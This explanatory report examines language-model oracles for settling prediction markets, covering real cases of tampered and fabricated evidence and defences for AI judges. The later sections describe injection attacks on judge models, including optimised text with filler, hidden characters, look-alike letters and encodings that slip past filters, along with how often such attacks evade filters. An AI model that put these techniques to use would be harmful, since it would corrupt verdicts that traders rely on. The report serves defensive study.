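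Hall also concedes that a model may misread an article, invent a fact or apply a rule inconsistently. Attackers could plant news stories, which would be expensive in major outlets but perhaps feasible in small ones, so Hall recommends using several independent sources. If every market creator picks a different model and prompt, trading is split among markets that are hard to compare. Hall suggests starting with low-stakes contracts and agreeing on standard combinations of model and prompt later. People would still decide which models to trust and how to handle obviously wrong answers.

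Hall argues that a model that makes mistakes only has to be predictable, because traders can account for a known tendency in the price. This protects traders more than it protects the price's accuracy as a forecast. If everyone expects the oracle to answer Yes even though nobody has signed an agreement, the price will reflect the oracle's likely answer instead of the chance of a signature. Hall makes the same complaint about badly resolved markets today. Fixing the model's weights also doesn't make its verdict predictable if the verdict depends on which pages a search returns that day.

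A fixed prompt can't repair a badly chosen rule either. Hall, for example, describes a market on when the US government shutdown would end, whose outcome depended on the website of the Office of Personnel Management. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the office didn't update its site until the 13th, so people who had bet that the shutdown would end on the 12th lost. A locked model with the same rule would presumably have given the same result.

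Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, a post from July 2026, makes the case for fixing the weights and the prompt more formally. Let Y be the true outcome, Ŷ the oracle's answer, θ the bets, and W everything else in the world, including the news. The oracle is *credibly neutral* if

Ŷ ⊥ θ | (Y, W)

For a given outcome and state of the world, an oracle's answer must not depend on who has bet what. Gensyn points out that an inanimate object such as a potato would pass this test, so an oracle must also be accurate.

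The definition of neutrality doesn't rule out the attack on the trade market. A trader who edits the encyclopedia to win a bet changes W, because the edited article is part of the world. An oracle that bases its answer on the article still counts as neutral, since the bets affect its answer only through W. Gensyn treats resistance to tampered data as a separate requirement and leaves most of it to later work, although its formula for challenge votes relies on neutrality.

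Hall works with the research lab of a16z, which has invested in this approach. The firm led funding rounds for Gensyn in 2023 and October 2025, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026).

### Hosted and local models on Delphi

Delphi opened on 22 April 2026. Anyone could trade, but at first only invited users could create markets. Gensyn (2026) promised in its press release that using verifiable AI models to settle markets would remove the risk of human manipulation. According to the documentation for the test version, however, a market's creator has considerable control over the result.

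A *hosted* model, such as GPT-5.3 or Claude 4.6, runs on a cloud provider's computers and searches the web itself. The creator runs the prompt and copies the response. Anyone who repeats the run may get a different answer, so traders have to trust both the provider and the creator, which Gensyn acknowledges. A creator who disliked the first response could ask again and publish only the second.

A *local* model has no internet access. The creator looks up the data, adds it to the end of the prompt and runs the model in software that makes the calculation repeatable. Graphics processors split a calculation into parallel parts and may combine them in a different order each time, which slightly changes the rounding. These differences can grow through the layers of a model until it writes a different answer. Gensyn fixes the order, so the same input gives the same output on any supported hardware.

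Each run produces a receipt with the model's exact version, the prompt, the settings and the output, along with hashes, short codes that reveal any later change to these items. Anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the result. Ben Fielding, Gensyn's chief executive, told The Block that a model's weights are fixed once the creator selects it. Traders can check this for a local model but have to trust the provider for a hosted one.

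Gensyn illustrates the limits of a receipt with a market on whether oil will exceed $120 by 14 April. The creator looks up the price, finds $107 and pastes it into the prompt. The model answers No, and anyone can confirm that it correctly reached that answer from the figure it was given. If the creator had typed $127 by mistake, the model would presumably have answered Yes, and the receipt would have been just as valid.

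A model can settle a market incorrectly even when the creator pastes in a real price and the model calculates correctly. Suppose the question is whether oil will go above $120 by 14 April. If "by 14 April" covers every day until then, a price of $107 on the last day doesn't settle the question, because oil may have gone above $120 a week earlier.

A receipt also covers only one run and doesn't show how many came before it, so a creator could reword the pasted data until the model gave the desired answer. Some creators will have a motive to do this. They earn 1.5% of the trading volume whatever the outcome, but they also keep a position in the market from their opening deposit, and the payout instructions provide for creators who hold the winning outcome.

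Traders can compare the pasted data with the sources listed on the market's page. This is easy for an oil price, which many outlets publish, but much harder for a web page if someone altered the page before the creator copied it and restored it afterwards. Gensyn has since added an option to have an outside company, rather than the creator, run the local model, but the receipt still can't show that the data is true.

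Repeatability also restricts the choice of model. Gensyn's software runs open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the documentation's example of a local judge is Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models Gensyn has checked for compatibility, accepted two thirds of the empty replies in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A market's creator may therefore have to give up a stronger model if they want others to be able to verify the verdict by repeating the run.

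### How often the answers match the record

Chainlink had GPT-4o settle 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets, each with more than $100,000 in trading. The system rewrote each question with explicit dates, collected web pages, and then reasoned from them to an answer. An answer counted as right if it exactly matched the outcome Polymarket had recorded.

UMA's bot runs alongside the people who propose answers, without affecting any payouts. By June 2025, UMA had run it on more than 3,000 markets and compared its answers with those of UMA's human-run oracle (UMA, 2025). For sports and asset prices, the bot writes a small program that fetches the figure from a data service. For open-ended questions, it uses Perplexity, a search service built on language models. An earlier prototype was right only about 60% of the time, mainly because it failed to retrieve current, reliable information, according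 to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025).

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, April 2026) examines 259 Polymarket markets in which someone had challenged a proposed answer and UMA had since reached a final decision. Five models answered each question three times, and the majority answer counted.

None of these tests used a reference answer from outside the market. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had an expert research by hand a random 100 of the questions they had generated. Their resolver combines three agents running Gemini 3 Pro and consults Claude Opus 4.5 when they disagree, so it isn't a single model, but the result is a useful comparison.

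| Oracle and cases | Reference answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---:|
| Chainlink, GPT-4o: all 1,660 outcomes | Outcome recorded by Polymarket | 89.3% |
| – sports | | 99.7% |
| – cryptocurrency | | 85.0% |
| – politics | | 84.3% |
| UMA's bot: all markets | Outcome from UMA's oracle | about 78% |
| – only markets that ended in Yes or No | | 95% |
| – sports and asset prices | | 99.3% |
| – how often someone says a word, leaving out "too early" | | 72% |
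| Wen and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1: 259 disputed markets | UMA's final decision | 89.6% |
| – Qwen Max | | 89.2% |
| – Claude Sonnet 4.5 | | 88.0% |
| – GPT-4o | | 78.4% |
| – GPT-4o's search version | | 71.4% |
| Bosse and colleagues: 100 generated questions | An expert's research | 96% |

An overall score depends heavily on the mix of questions. If Chainlink's test covered only its three categories, about 30% of the outcomes were in sports. Raising that share to half would lift the same model's overall score to about 92%.

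UMA attributes the gap between 78% and 95% to caution. Its oracle can answer Yes, No, an even split or "too early". The bot is meant to avoid any answer it can't fully defend, so it may answer "too early" when people have already settled on Yes or No. The 95% figure excludes these difficult questions of timing. The bot also starts only after a person has proposed an answer, which is a sign that evidence exists, so its score doesn't show how well it would judge on its own when a question is ready to be settled.

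Testing on past markets can also make the task easier than it would be live. Wen and colleagues told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but only the prompt enforced this. A model that ignored the instruction could have read reports of the decision. Bosse and colleagues resolved their questions in January 2026, at least two weeks after the last deadline, and had already discarded questions that looked ambiguous or hard to resolve. They found four errors in 100 and estimated that the true error rate was between 1.6% and 9.8%.

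All the models in these tests were about a year old or older by December 2026. Current ones may well do better.

### Agreement with a disputed vote

Most of these tests count an answer as correct if it matches the official outcome. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) compares GPT-4o's 89.3% with 98.2% for people and concludes that models still make many more errors. The figure for people is the share of human proposals to UMA that nobody challenged, so it counts a wrong proposal as a success if nobody challenges it. That proposal also becomes the official outcome, so a model that gave the right answer would be marked wrong.

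The comparison is also unfair to people because, according to UMA, more than 80% of challenges concern proposals made too early, which may still name the outcome that later wins. Neither figure measures how often people are right.

The reference answer is even less reliable for disputed markets, because people disagreed about the outcome and a vote decided it. UMA's voters can bet on the markets they judge. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* found that at least one voter had done so in nearly a fifth of disputes over one year. In one market, worth more than $200 million, the voters decided that Ukraine's President Zelensky had not worn a suit, although the BBC and other outlets had called his outfit a suit.

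DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 232 of the 259 votes, or 89.6%. If 26 of the votes, about 10%, were wrong, the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to almost 100% with that same agreement rate. It would be right on 206 of the 259 yes-or-no markets if it agreed with all 26 wrong votes, and on 258 if it disagreed with all of them.

A model's consistency doesn't show whether its answers are right. GPT-4o's search version gave the same answer all three times in 86% of the disputed markets, compared with 64% for ordinary GPT-4o, but the search version agreed with UMA less often.

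### Mistakes that come from the context

Chainlink found that GPT-4o had trouble telling whether a page appeared before or after the event it described. Rewriting questions with explicit dates consistently improved the answers, though Chainlink doesn't report by how much. In the trade market, the press release of 29 June announces a ceremony "in the coming days". A model that loses track of the date could assume the ceremony had already happened.

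In Kota's terms, that would be forecasting instead of resolving, because the press release only makes a signature likely. UMA found that Perplexity sometimes inferred results that the facts didn't support, so the bot's checking program can send an answer back with a request to keep to the facts. None of these tests shows how many errors came from mistaking forecasts for results.

Sometimes every page is relevant but none contains the answer. Chainlink's system struggled to determine whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, because news articles rarely report such counts. UMA's bot has to find the right video and an accurate transcript to decide how often Donald Trump said "steel mill" at a rally.

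A page can also contain the answer but come from a source that the rules don't allow. Bosse and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept the snippets in Google's search results without checking whether the source was allowed. Their expert cancelled three of the 100 questions because the permitted source had not published the data. The resolver cancelled only one of these and answered Yes or No to the other two.

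Unusually, UMA's bot takes the market price into account. Its checking program marks an answer as unsafe if the price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite outcome. This can catch a faulty data feed, but it also gives traders a way to influence the oracle. If the newspaper's headline about a "sealed" deal pushed Yes to 90 cents, the program would reject the correct answer, No. After four failed attempts, the bot answers "too early" and tries again five minutes later, so a misled crowd would delay the correct answer rather than reverse it. Such an oracle also fails Gensyn's test of neutrality, because the bets directly affect its answer.

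Vague rules leave the model to decide what the question means. Gensyn reports that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement on Delphi's test version, but it doesn't describe any cases.

It may be difficult to spot such rules in advance. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed markets and asked which would lead to a dispute. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports, and that the wording of the rules is not decisive. However, GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, which is very unlikely to happen by chance with so many markets. Reversing its predictions would have given 60% accuracy, higher than any of the four models achieved. The rules therefore contain some information about future disputes, even if these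 models used it badly.

### No published case of a wrong payout

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of a deployed language-model oracle paying the wrong side of a market. Markets do pay out wrongly for other or unknown reasons. Autodidacts' *All Polymarket temperature markets have disappeared* collects complaints from May 2026 about wrong results in temperature markets for Miami, Mexico City and other cities. The rumoured cause was an oracle bug, but no evidence links it to a language model. Kalshi, a large US exchange, wrongly graded some markets on how many games American football teams would win. Next Event Horizon's *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* could not establish how this happened.

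The lack of published cases is weak evidence that language-model oracles are reliable. UMA's bot had not decided any payouts when UMA published its results, and Delphi has been open only since April. Delphi also aims for niche subjects, where few people may know the true outcome or have enough money at stake to investigate. Gensyn's remark about vague prompts suggests that some settlements were wrong during testing. For markets settled by local models, outsiders could look for other wrong settlements by comparing the data in each receipt with its source.

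## Documented cases of tampered, fabricated and unsuitable evidence

Bad evidence has already changed who gets paid on prediction markets. Most of the published cases did not involve a language-model oracle. In some, a fixed rule tied the payout to a single source. In another, human voters decided the outcome, and several cases never reached a resolution. These cases show the kinds of evidence a language-model oracle could be given.

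| Case | Fault in the evidence | Who or what decided | Known effect on a payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris temperature, April 2026 | Suspected tampering with a sensor | A fixed rule naming one weather station | Winners kept their money |
| Map of Myrnohrad, November 2025 | An unauthorised edit | A fixed rule naming one map | The market paid Yes |
| Missile near Beit Shemesh, March 2026 | Threats to make a journalist change a report | Human voters | None known; the report stayed as it was |
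| Polymarket's news timelines, 2026 | Invented events and citations | No decision; a language model wrote the text | None known |
| Interest-rate annotation, March 2026 | An invented announcement | No decision | None known |
| Median Strategies polls, 2026 | Invented polls | No decision | None known |
| End of the US shutdown, November 2025 | A genuine website, updated a day late | A fixed rule naming that website | People with the right date lost |
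| Objection AI, 2026 | No documented fault | Language models | No market involved |

Hidden instructions and false evidence need different defences, and a test for prompt injection won't reveal whether a model is vulnerable to false evidence. A hidden instruction tells the model what to answer, while false evidence misstates a fact and leaves the model to draw the conclusion. A model that ignores every command in its evidence may still answer Yes if a trader changes the date of the signature in the encyclopedia article to 29 June, because it is applying the market's rules to the false date.

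### Tampering with a source

#### The Paris thermometer

Polymarket's users could bet on the highest temperature in Paris each day. Polymarket settled these bets using readings from one station of the national weather service, Météo-France, at Charles de Gaulle airport. On the evening of 6 April 2026, the reading jumped by about 4°C. On 15 April it rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity fell sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). The second spike ended about half an hour after its peak. Both spikes lasted long enough to set the day's high, according to The Spokesman-Review's *France investigates temperature spikes that led to big payouts on Polymarket*.

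One trader staked $119 on 15 April and made a profit of $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The trader paid about half a cent for each share that returned $1, so the market had put the chance of this outcome at roughly one in 180. The stake was 20 times the trader's usual one. An account only a few days old had already won about $14,000 by betting on the first spike.

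The suspicion of tampering is well supported but unconfirmed. Météo-France inspected the station and complained to the airport police, citing "physical findings on one of our instruments", as quoted in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026). The claim that someone used a hairdryer comes from guesses on internet forums. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed the cause. There appears to have been no arrest or official finding by early December.

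Polymarket switched its Paris markets to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April. Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that the company did not announce the change or reverse the payouts. Critics pointed out that the new rule still depends on a single data provider.

No other station in the area recorded the spikes. A model with detailed readings from several stations could therefore have detected the fault, as members of a French weather forum did, but one that read five weather websites might have missed it, because all five could take their Paris figure from the same sensor. A page that lists only the day's high also wouldn't show that the temperature lasted only a few minutes.

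Even if the model had noticed the spike, it would have had to answer 22°C, because the rule was to use the highest reading at the station. It could have answered differently only if the rules had included a clause about faulty instruments, or had at least allowed it to answer "too early" and wait for Météo-France to inspect the station.

Pilots and air traffic controllers also rely on these data. Ruben Hallali, one of the meteorologists who reported the spikes, was watching the station because his firm certifies insurance policies that pay out automatically when the weather meets a set condition. The same attack could trigger those payments, whether or not a language model reads the thermometer.

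#### The map of Myrnohrad

The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, publishes an interactive map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket used it to settle a market on whether Russia would capture a road junction in Myrnohrad by 15 November 2025. Shortly before the market resolved, someone edited the map to show the junction under Russian control. The market paid the people who had bet on Yes, and the edit was gone by the next morning, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. Users had put $1.3 million into the market, and Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town when the article appeared.

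The Institute for the Study of War confirmed the false edit in its *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), which calls the edit unauthorised and apologises to readers but does not mention bets. On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from its map credits and website, and an unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had lost the job. The motive is still an allegation, and there appears to be no public evidence that the researcher placed a bet or took money for the edit.

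The timing of the edit is also uncertain. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* places the apparent capture just before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington, but the institute dates the edit to the night of 15–16 November.

A copy of the rules on Struct, a site that tracks market data, contains two clauses that conflict here. Under the first, the junction counted as captured if any part of it was red on the map by the deadline, even if control was later lost. Under the second, temporary errors in the map did not count. A model that answered on the night would probably have said Yes, because it would have seen a red junction and no statement that the red was a mistake. The institute disowned the edit on 17 November, so a model that waited until then could have applied the second clause and answered No.

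The rules allowed the use of a rival map, DeepStateMap, only if the institute's map was unavailable. A second map might not have helped anyway, because honest maps of a battle also disagree. In late October, shortly before another resolution, the institute's map showed a Russian advance to a railway in Kupiansk that two rival maps did not show. Some traders suspect foul play there too, but a difference between maps is weak evidence of it.

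As a made-up example, suppose that 1,000 places newly turn red on one map, 10 of them by mistake. A rival map has none of those mistakes but is late to show 297 (30%) of the 990 correct changes. The maps then differ in 297 + 10 = 307 places, and the first map is right in 297 of them. A model that rejected every unconfirmed change would reject all 10 mistakes but also 297 correct changes. The same kind of check should work much better for temperatures, because neighbouring thermometers seldom diverge by 5°C for a few minutes and then agree again.

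The institute now posts a note on the map while staff are changing it, and another when the day's version is final. An oracle could wait for the second note if its software passes the note to the model along with the map. But an unauthorised edit made after the second note would still look official.

Locking the model, as Hall proposes in the a16z crypto article, would not have helped here, because the locked model would still have had to use the map to settle the market.

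#### The missile report

After an explosion near Beit Shemesh, outside Jerusalem, on 10 March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of The Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground. People on Polymarket had bet on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and the rules excluded intercepted missiles. *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes emails asking him to correct the story to say that only debris had fallen. One bettor offered to pay another journalist to persuade him, and someone who claimed to have $900,000 at risk sent death threats. Fabian did not change the story and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved.

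The threats against the journalist, Fabian, are well documented, and the Washington Post's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) includes messages that the newspaper reviewed. It is harder to establish what fell near Beit Shemesh. Fabian cites the size of the explosion and verbal confirmation from the Israeli military, but the military's daily report did not mention a missile strike. Holders of a cryptocurrency token vote on such disputes. The prediction market was still open on 16 March, with prices strongly favouring Yes.

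Traders bet most of the money after the explosion. By the Washington Post's count, about $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, and traders bet another $7 million while the voters argued. The incentive to tamper with evidence can therefore grow long after a market's creator has chosen the sources and judged them safe.

If Fabian had given in, a model reading several sources might well have accepted the false version. The altered article would have matched the military's daily report, and a correction in a newspaper normally makes a story more credible. Outlets that had quoted the original could have copied the correction. The bettors also only had to remove the confirmation of a strike, not prove that the missile had been intercepted, because No would win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours.

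In this case, someone circulated a cruder forgery, a fake screenshot of an email in which Fabian appeared to admit the error and promise a correction. A model that opened the article would have found no correction, but one given only social media posts could have treated the email as genuine.

Market prices are a poor substitute for such checks. In the Myrnohrad market, the last trades Struct lists priced Yes at more than 99 cents, so the price check in UMA's bot would have supported the false map.

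### Fabricated material

#### Polymarket's news timelines

Polymarket displays a news timeline, written by a language model, beside many of its largest markets. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, examined more than 65,000 entries in the timelines of 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake. The Associated Press confirmed that 353 web addresses cited as its articles were not real AP stories. One entry citing such an address falsely reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a presidential run. Another timeline reported that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, lost a re-election bid in July 2025 and won it two months later.

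Some false entries were based on real articles. On 23 May, the Financial Times reported that the US and Iran were "edging closer" to an agreement. A site in Pravda, a pro-Russian influence network, presented this as a completed deal. Polymarket's timeline apparently took the claim from that site but credited it to the Financial Times. The Tow Center found more than a thousand citations of the network across Polymarket, dozens of them credited to other news organisations.

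The timelines are labelled as playing no role in how a market resolves, and there appears to be no published case in which one did. They could still reach an oracle indirectly, because a search about an event can return the market's own page.

A model that followed the links would have caught many of the invented AP stories because the pages did not exist, but a model given the timeline's text alone would have had only a plausible summary and the name of a respected agency to go on. The Iranian entry was harder to catch because its link worked. Exposing it meant noticing that the link led to a different publisher, then finding the original article and comparing the two.

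The timelines also attached invented events to real price movements. If a model checked whether Ocasio-Cortez's price had fallen on the stated date, the trading data could appear to confirm the story, even though a fall in price is evidence only that people sold.

#### The interest-rate annotation

*Polymarket Annotation Injection*, a post on the blog dgellow, describes a suspicious entry dated 4 March 2026 in the timeline of a Polymarket market on US interest rates. The entry contained an announcement of an emergency cut to zero and instructions to withdraw money through an outside website, which apparently nobody had registered. The blogger suspected that an outsider might be able to write to the timeline, but did not test this, and thought the entry could equally be test data that Polymarket had left on the live site. The post reports no effect on a market's resolution.

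A person had to open a tab to see the entry, but a web search returned its full text to Anthropic's model Claude, which recognised it as phishing.

The entry combined false evidence with an instruction that made it easy to recognise as a scam, so Claude's response is weaker evidence of how it would have handled the false rate cut alone. On a market about interest rates, one matter-of-fact sentence reporting a cut would be more useful to an attacker than a demand to withdraw funds. A model could catch the false report by checking the Federal Reserve's own announcements, but it would be more likely to repeat the report if the packet contained only the market page and other pages that had copied the entry.

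#### Polls from a firm that did not exist

About two months before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several news organisations reported polls by a company called Median Strategies. Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old, had invented the company and its figures, which covered the Los Angeles mayor's race and elections in Wisconsin and Nevada. Many people suspected an attempt to manipulate prediction markets. Prakash called the fake polls a social experiment and denied placing any related bets. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* cites two people with knowledge of the trades, who said that Kalshi, a prediction market, found no such bets on his account.

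The article mentions no effect on a resolution. An ordinary election market pays on the election's result, so a false poll can mislead forecasters but gives a resolver no evidence of that result. A market on a candidate's polling average would be more exposed to fake polls. Kalshi's spokesman said that its election markets barely reacted to the fake polls, but the company has an interest in presenting its traders as good at filtering out misinformation.

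A model that counted sources would have found plenty of support for the Los Angeles poll, because several outlets had reported it and the mayor, Karen Bass, had promoted it on social media. All of them were repeating the same invented numbers. To detect this, the model would have had to trace the reports back to the polling company and look for signs that the company existed, such as earlier polls or identifiable staff.

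Prediction markets' own publicity can create the same false agreement. Axios' *Prediction markets have a fake news problem* describes a misleading Polymarket post claiming that deportations were projected to cost Minnesota a seat in Congress. The claim seems to have been based on a commentator's headline. The Department of Homeland Security amplified the post before Polymarket deleted it. A model that found the claim on both accounts could easily mistake the department's post for official confirmation.

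### A genuine source that answers another question

In the shutdown market, the government website named in the rule changed on 13 November 2025, a day after the president signed the funding bill. Nobody falsified anything. Hall's a16z crypto article does not name the platform and describes the reason for the delay as unclear. In the Zelensky suit market, people disagreed about what to call an outfit, whereas the source in the shutdown market was clear but tracked something slightly different from what people were betting on.

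More sources could have made a model's verdict worse here. The model would have learned from news reports that the shutdown ended on the 12th. But if the rule was based on when the website showed the end, the correct verdict was the 13th, however unfair that seemed to traders. If the rule had been based on when the shutdown actually ended, with the website only as a convenient reference, the same reports would have corrected the error. A model needs the exact rule to know which case applies, and the market's creator has to choose between them before anyone bets.

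The model would also need dated copies of the page to determine when it changed. A visit to the website on 14 November could have shown that the government was open, but not when the notice first appeared.

Objection AI is the only case here in which language models were the judges. Aron D'Souza, a lawyer involved in the lawsuit that brought down the publisher Gawker Media, launched it in spring 2026 as a "private AI tribunal" for disputed claims in the media. *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (Parmar, 2026) reports that the subjects before it included whether the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted the drug ivermectin, as a "horse dewormer", to cure Covid-19, and Senator Bernie Sanders's claims that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, is a war criminal.

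The site went offline in late May. D'Souza said this was because customers wanted more complex investigations, and a notice promised a rebuilt, "primary sourced" version. The subjects alone are not enough to assess the models' evidence or verdicts, so the case is not a documented success or failure of a language-model judge.

With both subjects, however, it would be easy to mistake a genuine source for sufficient evidence. A recording of Rogan discussing ivermectin would not by itself settle whether he had promoted it as a cure. A formal accusation of war crimes would be relevant to Sanders's claim but would not be a conviction. A model could quote ten such sources correctly and still reach an unjustified verdict without a definition of what counts as promoting a cure, or of whether "war criminal" requires a court's judgment. In a prediction market, the written rules are supposed to supply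 those definitions.

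## Filtering and restricting what the judge reads

An operator can try to protect a verdict by blocking, cleaning or reshaping text before the judge reads it, but each of these steps can also discard something the judge needs. In the trade agreement market, the decisive evidence is one date in a news agency's report, and a filter that deleted the sentence containing that date could do as much damage as a forged report.

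### Limiting authors, sources and items

The simplest restriction is to limit who can write to the judge's input. *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe*, from GenLayer, a blockchain network on which several language models vote on decisions, advises developers to avoid direct text from users where possible. It recommends writing the prompt into the program's code and giving users only restricted fields. A menu of country names, for example, prevents an attacker from entering a command, but it also prevents an honest trader from submitting evidence such as a photograph of a signed treaty. This restriction is impossible for essays, CVs and papers, because the judge has to read the author's own words.

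A limit on input length is still possible. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) tested 15 attacks and eight defences across 13 judge models, as well as a judging service sold by Alibaba. Standard attacks barely changed the service's scores for one flawed answer. The researchers then optimised the answer without removing its errors and appended repetitive filler. The overall score ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the filler. The experiment doesn't suggest where to set a limit, because it used a single answer and the score rose and fell irregularly.

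An oracle's operator can restrict the judge to an approved list of sources. Suppose the list for the trade market contains the two governments' websites and three news agencies. The judge would read the press release and the agency's report, but not the blogger's post, the newspaper with the misleading headline, or the encyclopedia article, which a trader could edit. For a smaller event, the same list might exclude the only local paper that sent a reporter. It also wouldn't have helped with the Paris thermometer or the map of Myrnohrad, because the rules of those markets named the faulty source.

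Software has to enforce the list because a model may fail to apply it, as Gemini 3 Pro did with search snippets. The software also has to check each page's actual address, because a page may contain a claim attributed to the wrong publisher, as Polymarket's timelines did.

Interference between neighbouring cases is easier to prevent, since each prompt can contain just one item. Caching keeps most of the saving from batching. A language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so if the instructions and marking scheme come before the item, the calculations for them are the same every time. The provider can store those calculations and reuse them for the next item.

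Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each item takes 100, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens. The input cost per item, in full-price tokens, is then:

- separate prompts without a cache: 1,000 + 100 = 1,100
- a batch of 25: (1,000 + 25 × 100) / 25 = 140
- separate prompts with a cache: 0.1 × 1,000 + 100 = 200

Batching saves 87% and caching saves 82%, but with caching the other 24 items can't affect an item's verdict. Irrelevant text within the item can still affect it.

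### Removing hidden text

The software next turns each page into plain text. *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution* (2026) tested instructions in nine positions, including off-screen text, image descriptions, invisible characters and look-alike letters from other alphabets. A cleaning program can keep only what a reader would see, delete the invisible characters and replace the look-alikes.

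Legitimate pages also use the features that these filters remove or replace. An image description may be the only text version of a chart, Persian spelling uses an invisible character, and replacing Cyrillic letters with Latin ones would garble a Russian source. A safer rule is to apply each filtering step only where it is harmless in the page's language.

Cleaning also helps the filters that come after it. Maloyan describes a 2024 contest in which models guarded a secret behind instructions and two filters. Attackers got past these by writing letters as numeric codes, splitting words or formatting a request as program code. Converting the text back to ordinary writing before filtering counters all three. It doesn't counter a plausible story, such as a claim that the request is part of a test, because there is nothing to convert. The layered defence lowered attack success from about 90% to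 15–25%, but these figures are for extracting secrets, not for changing verdicts.

### Filters for commands and unusual text

A keyword filter searches for phrases typical of injections. Maloyan and Namiot used a short list of suspicious phrases and five patterns, which covered orders to disregard earlier instructions and demands for a particular score. Their filter deleted the matching text or replaced it with something neutral.

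A perplexity filter looks for text that a language model finds hard to predict. For n tokens, where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 20 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing each token from 20 equally likely options. Optimised attacks often contain strange strings with a high perplexity. Maloyan and Namiot calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and flagged text that scored below 5 or above 100, or whose perplexity swung widely from one passage to the next. They also trained a classifier on 10,000 harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows the share of attacks that each filter missed.

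| Attack | Perplexity | Keywords | Classifier | All three together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain instruction | 45.3% | 32.1% | 39.8% | 18.5% |
| Instruction after a run of rare words | 38.2% | 42.5% | 45.6% | 22.3% |
| Instruction after relevant-looking text | 52.7% | 58.3% | 61.2% | 35.6% |
| Optimised attack | 58.4% | 63.7% | 67.5% | 42.1% |

The keyword filter detected 68% of the plain instructions but only 36% of the optimised attacks. If the three filters had missed attacks independently, only 25% (0.584 × 0.637 × 0.675) of the optimised attacks would have passed all three. The measured share was 42.1%, so the filters tended to miss the same attacks. Adding another filter of this sort may therefore help less than expected from its individual score.

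It is unclear whether these percentages count the attacks that passed the filter or only those that also swayed the judge. Maloyan's October 2026 thesis reports the same figures as the optimised attack's success rate with the filter in place. Without any filter, that attack succeeded 58.6% of the time on average. If 42.1% is the share that passed all three filters, the final success rate would be nearer 0.421 × 0.586 = 25%.

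Neither version of the figures includes how much clean text the filters flagged. Li, Xu and colleagues measured both how many attacks were caught and how much clean text was flagged, for judges of translations. Without a defence, attacks on these judges succeeded about 60% of the time.

| Defence | Attacks that still succeeded | Clean input preserved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% |
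| Perplexity filter, passage by passage | 21.7% | 40.0% |
| Language model as detector | 27.3% | 66.7% |
| Splitting words into unusual tokens | 16.8% | 29.7% |
| Marks around the material | 61.1% | 93.4% |
| Instructions repeated after the material | 63.8% | 92.2% |
| Warning in the instructions | 61.8% | 93.0% |
| Structured format with reserved markers | 59.8% | 84.1% |

For the three detectors, the last column shows the share of clean inputs they let through. For the other defences, it shows how well the judge's normal scores survived. The perplexity filter therefore blocked 57% of the clean inputs. The losses varied widely between the six translation directions, which included Yoruba. A filter is likely to classify text as unusual if its language was rare in the training data of the filter's model.

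Splitting words into unusual tokens breaks up the exact strings that optimised attacks rely on. It blocked the most attacks, but it distorted ordinary text so badly that it would be of little use to a judge.

Newer detectors can be just as indiscriminate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) excluded two public detectors as unusable because they flagged every harmless passage of software documentation in the test. One of them also flagged two of five plain sentences, such as a remark about nice weather. Software documentation and market rules are both full of legitimate instructions, so a detector that has learned to associate instructions with attacks would likely wrongly flag both.

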